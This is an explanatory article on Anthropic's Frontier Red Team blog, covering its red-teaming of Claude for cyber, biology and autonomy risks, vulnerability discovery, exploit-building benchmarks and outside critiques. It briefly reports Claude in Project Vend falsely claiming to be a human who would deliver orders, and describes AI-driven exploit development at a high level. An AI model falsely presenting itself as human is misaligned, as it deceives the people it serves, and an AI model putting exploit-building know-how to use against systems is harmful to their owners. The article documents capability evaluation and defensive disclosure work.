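# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team Blog (red.anthropic.com)

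## What the blog is and why Anthropic started it

The site red.anthropic.com is a research blog from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Most of its posts come from the Frontier Red Team, an internal group that tests what Claude can do in areas that matter to national security, chiefly hacking, biology and acting in the world without human help. The posts began in June 2025. Their subjects range from flaws that Claude found in widely used software to a small office shop that Claude ran at a loss.

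Much of the blog concerns computer security, and a few terms recur. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working program that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should forbid. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. Uplift, which matters most in the biology work, is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other resources, such as a search engine.

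Two Anthropic documents also come up often. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes with a model. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the protections and risk assessments that Anthropic requires at stated capability thresholds.

### The team before the blog

Logan Graham has led the Frontier Red Team since November 2022, according to the CV Graham (2025) gave the US Congress. The team's method goes back to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Anthropic published the post five days after joining commitments at the White House to test its systems for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

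Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had used crowdworkers for this before, but a crowdworker cannot tell whether an answer about a pathogen is right, so the company brought in specialists. They first work out which pieces of information a dangerous project would require, in what combination, and how accurate they would need to be. A single alarming answer often matters little, because causing real harm tends to take a long chain of correct steps. The specialists then spend 100 hours or more with the model, and Anthropic turns what they learn into automated tests it can rerun on later models.

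In a trial run on biology, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months working with Claude through an interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public product. Claude gave expert-level answers rarely in most areas but more often in some, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without protections could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but worried that the risk could become real within two to three years. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish and briefed governments and other labs instead, so readers could not check most of these findings.

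The Frontier Red Team tries to find out what Claude could do without safeguards (the classifiers, refusals and access rules that limit harmful use of a released model) and what next year's model will add. Testing whether a user can get past those safeguards and trick the released Claude into an answer it should refuse is a different job. The two jobs overlap, since the 2023 experts also had to learn how to get around refusals. But Anthropic has a separate Safeguards team. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes that team's work as identifying misuse, responding to threats and building defences. The company tests those defences with a programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks and, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, with an automated system that was working by October 2026.

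By March 2025, the Frontier Red Team had a year of results from four model releases. In Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the team reported "early warning" signs in cyber and biology, but judged that models did not yet substantially raise national security risks.

The cyber evidence came mostly from capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately insecure software to find a hidden code. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of one set written for high-school students to nearly all of it. On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, up from about five percent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. The team also wrote new challenges to check that Claude had not seen the answers in training.

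A more realistic test, run with experts at Carnegie Mellon University, used simulated networks of about 50 computers. No model could complete an attack without help. With a toolkit that security researchers had written, Claude and other models closely reproduced a real theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. One of the blog's earliest posts came from this work.

In biology, Claude had gone within a year from scoring below leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them. The team also ran a small controlled study in which people planned, on paper only, how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude seemed to do better than those with just the internet, an effect called uplift, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Both results are weak evidence because the groups were small and a written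 plan is little indication of what its author could do in a laboratory.

In the same post, Anthropic made the commercial argument that this work helps the company move faster because it has decided in advance which results would call for more security.

### The case for publishing, and the doubts

The blog started three months later. Anthropic says it modelled the blog on the informal research updates from its Alignment Science team, which works on making models safe and honest, and its Interpretability team, which studies what happens inside them. It hoped the same approach would be useful to policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers.

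According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), the team also worried that security professionals had not grasped how far AI agents had come at hacking tasks, or how much defenders could gain from them. Private briefings to governments do not fix that, because the people who defend ordinary networks have to hear about it too.

Publicity was part of the team's job, which is unusual. When Goldman (2025) profiled the team for Fortune that September, in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, it had about 15 researchers and sat in Anthropic's policy division, under the co-founder Jack Clark. (Goldman dates the blog's launch to August 2025, though its earliest posts carry June dates.) The comparable teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sit closer to technical security and research. In Goldman's reading, Anthropic's team probes for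 risks, tells the public about them, and also works as a kind of marketing, particularly in Washington.

Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, told Goldman that companies that build their strategy around safety and transparency help shape the rules, and that trust decides who gets the most sensitive work. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University and was also interviewed by Goldman, argued that a red team's place in an organisation shapes its incentives, and that the placement of Anthropic's team probably gives the company leverage with the government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went much further, accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using safety fears to win rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie".

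Clark told Goldman that the placement was deliberate and that the team exists to produce evidence for company decisions and public debate. Clark said safety is the main purpose, but Anthropic also expects a far larger market for AI to follow. Graham reported knowing of no other team with the explicit task of finding these risks as fast as possible and telling the world.

These accounts are compatible, since Anderson and Weedon were talking about incentives and neither named a finding that the team had exaggerated or buried. Still, the incentive is awkward because an alarming result about Claude is also an advertisement for its capabilities. The obvious remedy is evidence that outsiders can check. But Clark said that some of the team's hacking tests are impossible to game because nobody has ever published them, which also prevents outsiders from rerunning them.

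Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed judging Anthropic instead by whether it would put its business second when its policy team raised a serious national-security concern. Lin said that in 2025 nobody could know. A reputation for safety was useful outside Washington too. Three months after Goldman's profile, Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that it was helping Anthropic win over big companies.

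In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into the new Anthropic Institute, together with its researchers on economics and on the social effects of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute's staff at about 30. Clark leads the Institute, while another executive, Sarah Heck, leads the public policy staff, who handle issues such as export controls. This weakens Weedon's objection but doesn't remove it, because the team is still under the same co-founder.

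### A shop and a robot dog

Autonomy is the blog's third subject, alongside hacking and biology. An AI agent that can earn money by itself could fund an attacker or gather resources that no human is monitoring. Anthropic gave both risks as reasons to take this work seriously.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm that had already tested models on a simulated vending business. Claude chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers over Slack, and emailed Andon Labs when it needed a person to fill the shelves. It also kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

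The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss and offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claude announced a plan to drop discount codes, then went back to offering them within days. Around 1 April, Claude also began claiming to be a human who would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

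Six months later, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claude could now see what each item had cost, use a web browser and keep customer records, and Anthropic told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Few weeks now ended in a loss, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic also added another Claude agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic therefore suspects that the business made money in spite of the chief executive.

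Staff could still talk the agents into bad deals. An employee once stopped the agents from signing a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids.

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together and kept adjusting them throughout. The customers changed too, as Anthropic said its staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. People also still stocked the shelves and helped the agents when they got into trouble. Even so, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that within a year the idea had led to AI-run stores and cafes.

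*Project Fetch*, published in November 2025, was closer to a proper experiment. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two groups of four, and only one group could use Claude. Each group had to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with software they had written themselves, and finally with no human steering.

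The group with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other group six. On tasks that both completed, Claude's group took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The group without Claude believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method, and made no progress until the organisers offered a hint. Without that hint, the gap would presumably have been wider. Neither robot managed to fetch the ball by itself.

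Anthropic acknowledged that two groups on a single day is a tiny sample. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so one group had just lost a tool it relied on. That probably made the difference between the groups larger than it would be for people new to AI.

Less than a year after the experiment, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, with a researcher doing little more than plugging in the laptop and approving commands. Claude took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that both groups had completed. The group that had Claude's help had taken 181 minutes, and the group without it had taken 361.

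Claude still could not control the ball well enough to nudge it home. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar weakness with a simulated robot arm. Models completed at most 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks when they moved the arm directly, and did far better when they could use software already trained to move it. Ilie and colleagues describe a sequence in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally the models work mostly alone. They say they had already seen this in cybersecurity.

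### From the blog to Anthropic's main site

Anthropic's main site has sometimes carried only a short version of the team's work. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, for example, refers readers to red.anthropic.com for the full details. Many of the blog's posts are now also on anthropic.com under the label "Frontier Red Team", including the August 2025 account of Claude in hacking competitions.

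Anthropic published the autumn 2026 posts on its main site, including one on proving security properties of open-source software and one on the origins of a cryptographic standard. The team's page there, which listed 38 posts in November 2026, is therefore a better guide to recent work than the blog's own index.

Anthropic has also changed its description of the team's work. On the blog, it was still promising analysis of "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and autonomous systems" in June 2026. On its main site, it has replaced "biosecurity" with "national security" and gives no reason for the change.

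The old address still hosts working tools, including OSS Scanner, which looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that opt in, and a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) counts the vulnerabilities it has reported to open-source maintainers and the fixes that followed. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told an open-source security mailing list about the dashboard in May 2026, and Anthropic was still updating the dashboard in November.

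## Finding and fixing software flaws

### What Claude could do in 2025

In 2025 Claude handled the easier parts of hacking well but made no progress on the hardest. Anthropic had Pattern Labs, a security firm since renamed Irregular, test Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 challenges in areas such as web applications, cryptography and networks. Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25, according to Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*. One improvement noted in Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) was that Opus 4 changed course when an approach failed, while earlier models kept repeating it.

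Small obstacles could still derail an attempt. Sonnet 4 once tried to save a script in a folder that did not exist. It identified the problem and created the folder, but then abandoned the script and tried something else.

Anthropic also entered Claude in seven hacking competitions between February and June 2025, mostly against humans. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude often placed in the top 25 percent, and it did so in three of the seven. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in a contest for high-school students and 30th of 161 in one that pitted AI against humans. At an invitation-only contest for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was briefly in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

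Claude placed 10th of 28 and 6th of 9 in two college network-defense contests, though it had some advantages over the human teams. It never logged on to one server because the login screen showed an animated aquarium, and the text-drawn fish filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of its task. Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest competitions. About 70 percent of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none.

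These contests use puzzles designed to have a solution. Finding an unknown flaw in real software is a different task, and there were signs that summer that models could help with it. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, teams used language models, including Claude, to search millions of lines of code. They found flaws the organisers had planted and some real ones that nobody had known about. Anthropic later cited these results as evidence of a shift.

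### Five hundred zero-days

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues made a much bigger claim in February 2026, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They reported that they had used the model to find and validate more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic gave the story first to Axios, whose *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) called the result an inflection point for defenders.

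Claude worked in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with current versions of open-source projects, ordinary programming utilities, debuggers and fuzzers. A fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Anthropic deliberately gave Claude no instructions on how to use these tools and no custom software to guide its search for flaws.

Language models sometimes invent flaws, and false reports had become a burden on open-source developers. The team therefore concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Such a flaw usually causes a crash or sets off an alarm in a checking tool, whereas a program with a logic error may keep running normally. Claude removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic's researchers then checked each of the first findings and wrote the patches by hand. As the number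 of findings grew, they hired outside researchers to help.

Carlini and colleagues described three of the flaws, which the maintainers had already patched. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, Claude failed to find a flaw by fuzzing or reading the code. It then read the project's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for places where the developers hadn't fixed the same mistake. In OpenSC, a smart-card tool, Claude searched for functions that programmers often misuse. The third flaw, in an image library called CGIF, came from an assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. Finding an exception takes some understanding of the compression method, so a fuzzer could run every line of the library and still miss the flaw.

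One reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) complained that three flaws out of 500 was not many, and added that it was unclear whether anyone could exploit the OpenSC flaw at all. The complaint was fair, although publishing details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers.

Anthropic has disclosed far more flaws since then. By 2 November 2026, its disclosure dashboard showed 230 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The dashboard lists the projects and the type of flaw once the private disclosure period ends. But the totals combine the findings of all Claude models since November 2025, so they don't show how many of the 500 from February turned out to be real.

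### Searching Firefox

The Firefox project, which Anthropic published in March 2026, is better evidence because the software's own developers judged the results.

The team's work on Firefox began as a harder test for Claude, because by late 2025 Opus 4.5 could solve nearly all of CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected old Firefox vulnerabilities and asked Claude to find them in earlier versions of the browser. Opus 4.6 found a surprisingly high percentage of them.

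That result was hard to interpret because old vulnerabilities have public descriptions and fixes. Claude might have seen some of them in training and been partly remembering the answers. So the team turned to the current version of Firefox. Nobody had yet reported the flaws still in it, so the training data didn't contain the answers. Claude could still use its general knowledge of past bugs, as a human researcher could.

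Claude started with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. After twenty minutes it reported a memory flaw. One researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two others confirmed it. The team then reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, and included a patch that Claude had written. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

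A Mozilla researcher then got in touch. After looking at a few more validated findings, Mozilla encouraged the team to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might not affect security. Over two weeks Claude found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. In all, the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, and most of the fixes went out in Firefox 148.

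Anthropic later said that all 112 reports were true positives, meaning each described a real bug, but they yielded only 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla could handle the volume partly because the reports included a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a suggested patch. Claude was much worse at exploiting these flaws than at finding them.

### Mythos Preview

A month later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's cyber abilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how they had it search for flaws in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

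The red team put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, then started a copy of Claude with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Claude read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code if needed. It then reported either no bug or a bug with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

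The team runs many copies of Claude in parallel and gives each a different file so that they don't all find the same bug. Claude first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting, and the search starts with the highest-rated files. A file of constants gets a 1, for example, and one that processes data from the internet gets a 5. Finally, another copy of Claude reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and matters, which filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

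The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Two mistakes in the code that handles network connections, one of them harmless by itself, together let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

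Claude found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. The flaw wasn't critical, and Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. A third example, in software that cloud providers use to keep customers' virtual machines apart, was still unpatched, so Anthropic did not name the product.

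Carlini and colleagues also said they had found thousands of other high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Readers could check this claim the least, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for some of them. A hash works like a document's fingerprint, so when Anthropic releases the full document, anyone can confirm that it existed in April.

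Outside experts reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. Anthropic extrapolated that there would be over a thousand critical flaws if the remaining reports were equally good. They might not be, because Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. By November, outside firms had examined 6,376 findings from all Claude models and confirmed that 94.2 percent were real, although that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

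### Was it a leap in discovery?

Mythos Preview clearly finds serious flaws. It is less clear how much better it is at this than the models before it.

The most sceptical account comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, and somebody else ran the scan of curl. He wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team judged one to be a real vulnerability of low severity, three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools.

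Other AI tools had already scanned curl, though. In the previous eight to ten months they had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, and each fix left less for Mythos Preview to find. The scan's methodology note also describes agents that read the source code and rechecked their findings against it, whereas in Anthropic's own searches Claude ran the program and confirmed crashes. Stenberg acknowledged that this was only one project and that the model might do better elsewhere. Still, if Mythos Preview had been much better than the earlier tools, it should have found more than one minor flaw that they had missed.

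A second challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities and so has an interest in the answer. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments), spotted a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. On the harder OpenBSD flaw, one small open model worked out the whole problem, while another declared the code robust.

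But Fort had already isolated the relevant function. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is searching the haystack. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also objected that the models had received detailed context and hints.

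The models also raised false alarms. After a reader noticed that one of them still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but also reported one in 12 of 18 runs on the fixed code. Anyone using such models across a whole operating system would have to sort through many false reports.

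AISLE's second attempt addresses part of this. In *System Over Model*, Fort ran OpenAI's smallest model over every file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 of them, and had the model recheck its own findings over several rounds. This left hundreds of candidate flaws. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD, whose maintainers confirmed at least one bug. Another report described a memory flaw that was apparently 26 years old, though its severity was still undecided. All of AISLE's scans and tests for the project cost under $100 in model use.

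Cheap models can find some real flaws without being told where to look. But AISLE had only a few confirmed results, which required further review, so this does not make the models equal to Mythos Preview.

A fair comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have both search the same code with the same budget. Anthropic comes closest with a test that runs its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. That is a real improvement, but only about a doubling, and a run with Mythos Preview may well cost more. Anthropic's count for Firefox rose from 22 flaws with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview, a figure repeated in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*. Without knowing how much searching went into each count, we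 can't tell how much of the increase came from the model.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, raised the same problem about the industry as a whole. It reported that the number of high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Spending may explain much of Mythos Preview's apparent effect. Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch AI considered fewer false positives and better judgement of severity to be the clearer gains. Those gains matter because people still have to check what the models find.

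### Project Glasswing

Anthropic provided access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The project started with twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations. It added roughly 150 more in June 2026. The partners use the model to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Firms under Chinese or Russian control cannot join, because Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models.

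In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used that exclusion as a natural experiment. The study compares how the number of vulnerabilities each firm disclosed per month changed between October 2025 and September 2026 at 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms without it. It assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the firms had access, and no effect when the analysis was repeated as if the launch had taken place a year earlier.

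Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm per month. High-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150 percent. The increase extended well beyond memory corruption, the type of flaw that Anthropic's posts mostly describe. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as easily verified ones. Vulnerabilities credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32, which is the most direct sign that access to the model caused the increase.

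The size of the effect depends heavily on which firms are used for comparison. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large firms from other countries, the increase was only about 40 percent, and the estimate was less certain. That comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms may have gained access to the model afterward, so it doesn't cover the summer, when the gap with the Chinese firms widened. The Glasswing firms also received credits along with the model, so Epoch AI's question about spending remains open.

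Mosk found no evidence that disclosing more flaws helped attackers. The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not measurably change. Independent researchers earn bounties for reporting flaws. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and moved on to other companies' software.

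### Has fixing kept up?

Fixing at the large companies seems to have kept up with what they disclose. Mosk looked at flaws that an outside programme had reported to vendors and found that the Glasswing firms fixed them no more slowly than before. However, these figures exclude flaws still waiting for a fix. By Anthropic's count, the partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. There may be a long queue of unfixed flaws that outsiders cannot see.

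In open-source software the queue is visible, and fixing has fallen far behind. The counts on Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026 were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
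| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them. Some of the rest are recent, and patches take time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says maintainers are dealing with more security reports in general, so Anthropic considers their workload when contacting them. Anthropic also has a backlog. It had sent maintainers fewer than a third of the findings that outside firms had confirmed, which it attributes to limited capacity.

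In April, contractors checked every report before Anthropic sent it. By November, nearly two thirds of the reports had gone out without that check, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. Some maintainers, including Mozilla, had asked for unchecked findings, but in small projects the checking then falls to volunteers, who have the least time for it.

Several of Anthropic's other projects are meant to help defenders directly. In January 2026 Anthropic described work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. OSS Scanner, the scanning service for open-source projects, draws on what Anthropic learned from Glasswing. Projects have to opt in, so its reports go to maintainers who want them, but someone still has to write and release the fixes.

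A more ambitious approach is formal verification, which means proving that a whole class of flaw is absent. In autumn 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used Claude to prove security properties in over 100 open-source libraries within a few weeks, and argued that language models make such proofs feasible on a much larger scale.

Each proof covers only the property being proved. For example, a proof that a library cannot crash with a memory error would not rule out mistakes in the library's logic. About 100 libraries is also a small number compared with the 680 open-source projects in which Anthropic has reported vulnerabilities.

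## Building working exploits

A proof of concept is an input that triggers a vulnerability, often by crashing the program. It proves only that the flaw is real and reachable, not that an attacker can exploit it. One flaw usually allows one forbidden action, such as reading or writing a piece of memory, and modern defences make a single action nearly useless. Linux, for example, loads its core code at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know what they will overwrite. A working exploit therefore often has to combine several flaws, and each step has to succeed.

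Maintainers can fix a flaw from a crash report, so a model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them mostly helps defenders. Ben Asher and colleagues made this argument about Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and warned that the gap between the two skills was unlikely to last. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and join them into a complete attack. Few people can do this work, which had limited the number of attackers. Defenders can also use exploits to tell which flaws are urgent and which reports are false alarms.

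In the Carnegie Mellon study, models had needed an expert-written toolkit to complete an attack. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could occasionally write an exploit by itself. The team gave it the Firefox flaws they had reported to Mozilla and asked for an exploit for each. To succeed, Claude had to read and write a file on the target computer, which a web page should never be able to do. The team ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and Claude succeeded in two cases. Ben Asher and colleagues called these exploits crude. The full browser would have stopped both, but the test environment lacked some of its defences, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious web page can do.

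### Mythos Preview in April 2026

A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. This figure counts successful attempts, not different flaws, and the test still ran without the sandbox. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the success rate in the system card's Firefox evaluation falls to 4.4 percent without the top two bugs. Mythos Preview was apparently very reliable on two flaws and much less so on the rest. Still, Opus 4.6 had almost always failed on the same set of flaws.

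In the team's test on open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused about twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none and only once got as far as the third of five levels of severity.

Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and asked it to pick the ones it might be able to exploit. It picked 40, and more than half of its attempts to gain full control of the machine succeeded. Memory may have helped, since the flaws were public and the model referred in a few cases to published explanations of how to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results, because Mythos Preview had written equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws. But most of those were still secret, so readers had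 to take this on trust.

Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. Its Linux exploits worked only for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

The post also describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for any of this and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, other developers' models are likely to acquire it too.

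### The FreeBSD dispute

In one of Anthropic's main examples, Mythos Preview found the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of an affected file server. According to Carlini and colleagues, no human helped after the first request.

FreeBSD's advisory, published twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, credited Carlini "using Claude" without specifying the version. flyingpenguin suspected that the flaw came from the team's earlier work with Opus 4.6. On 21 April it published a correction because Carlini had written to confirm that Mythos Preview made the discovery. Carlini also explained that the model had worked inside two programs, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, which Carlini had written and pointed at FreeBSD.

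flyingpenguin kept its other objections. It argued that most readers would take "fully autonomously" to mean more than this, and that FreeBSD lacks two defences that a modern Linux system has. Three days after the advisory, the security firm Calif.io had also used Opus 4.6 to produce two working exploits for the same flaw in about four hours. flyingpenguin complained that Anthropic never mentioned this. In fact Carlini and colleagues did mention it, without naming the firm, and added that Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance.

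The objection about Opus 4.6 is still a good one. The FreeBSD case shows that Mythos Preview could exploit a fairly easy target with less help than the previous model needed. It also shows why finding flaws and exploiting them need separate tests. One of the small models that AISLE tried on this flaw gave it a near-maximum severity score but labeled it unexploitable.

### Three benchmarks

A few chosen examples can't show how large the improvement was. Security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this complaint in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, calling Anthropic's examples "a highlight reel". They wanted to know how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms or wrote attacks that didn't work. They expected it to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and industrial control systems, though an attacker who knew such a system well might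 compensate for that weakness. They called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for outside researchers.

Five weeks later, Cheng and colleagues published results from three benchmarks, which at least show how often the model failed to build an exploit.

ExploitBench comes from Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. A program then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker wants. V8's sandbox stays on. A full score is comparable to taking over a browser tab, but not the computer.

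Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 to run its own code, counting three ordinary attempts at each flaw and three with extra prompts about its remaining budget. No other model did this under the same conditions, although one did so on two flaws when using its own proprietary software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, then gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

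Some of the 41 flaws already had public exploits, which a model might remember, but Lee's account of one case is evidence against simple copying. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan that Lee and the developer of an existing exploit had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. Lee said there was no public information on the technique.

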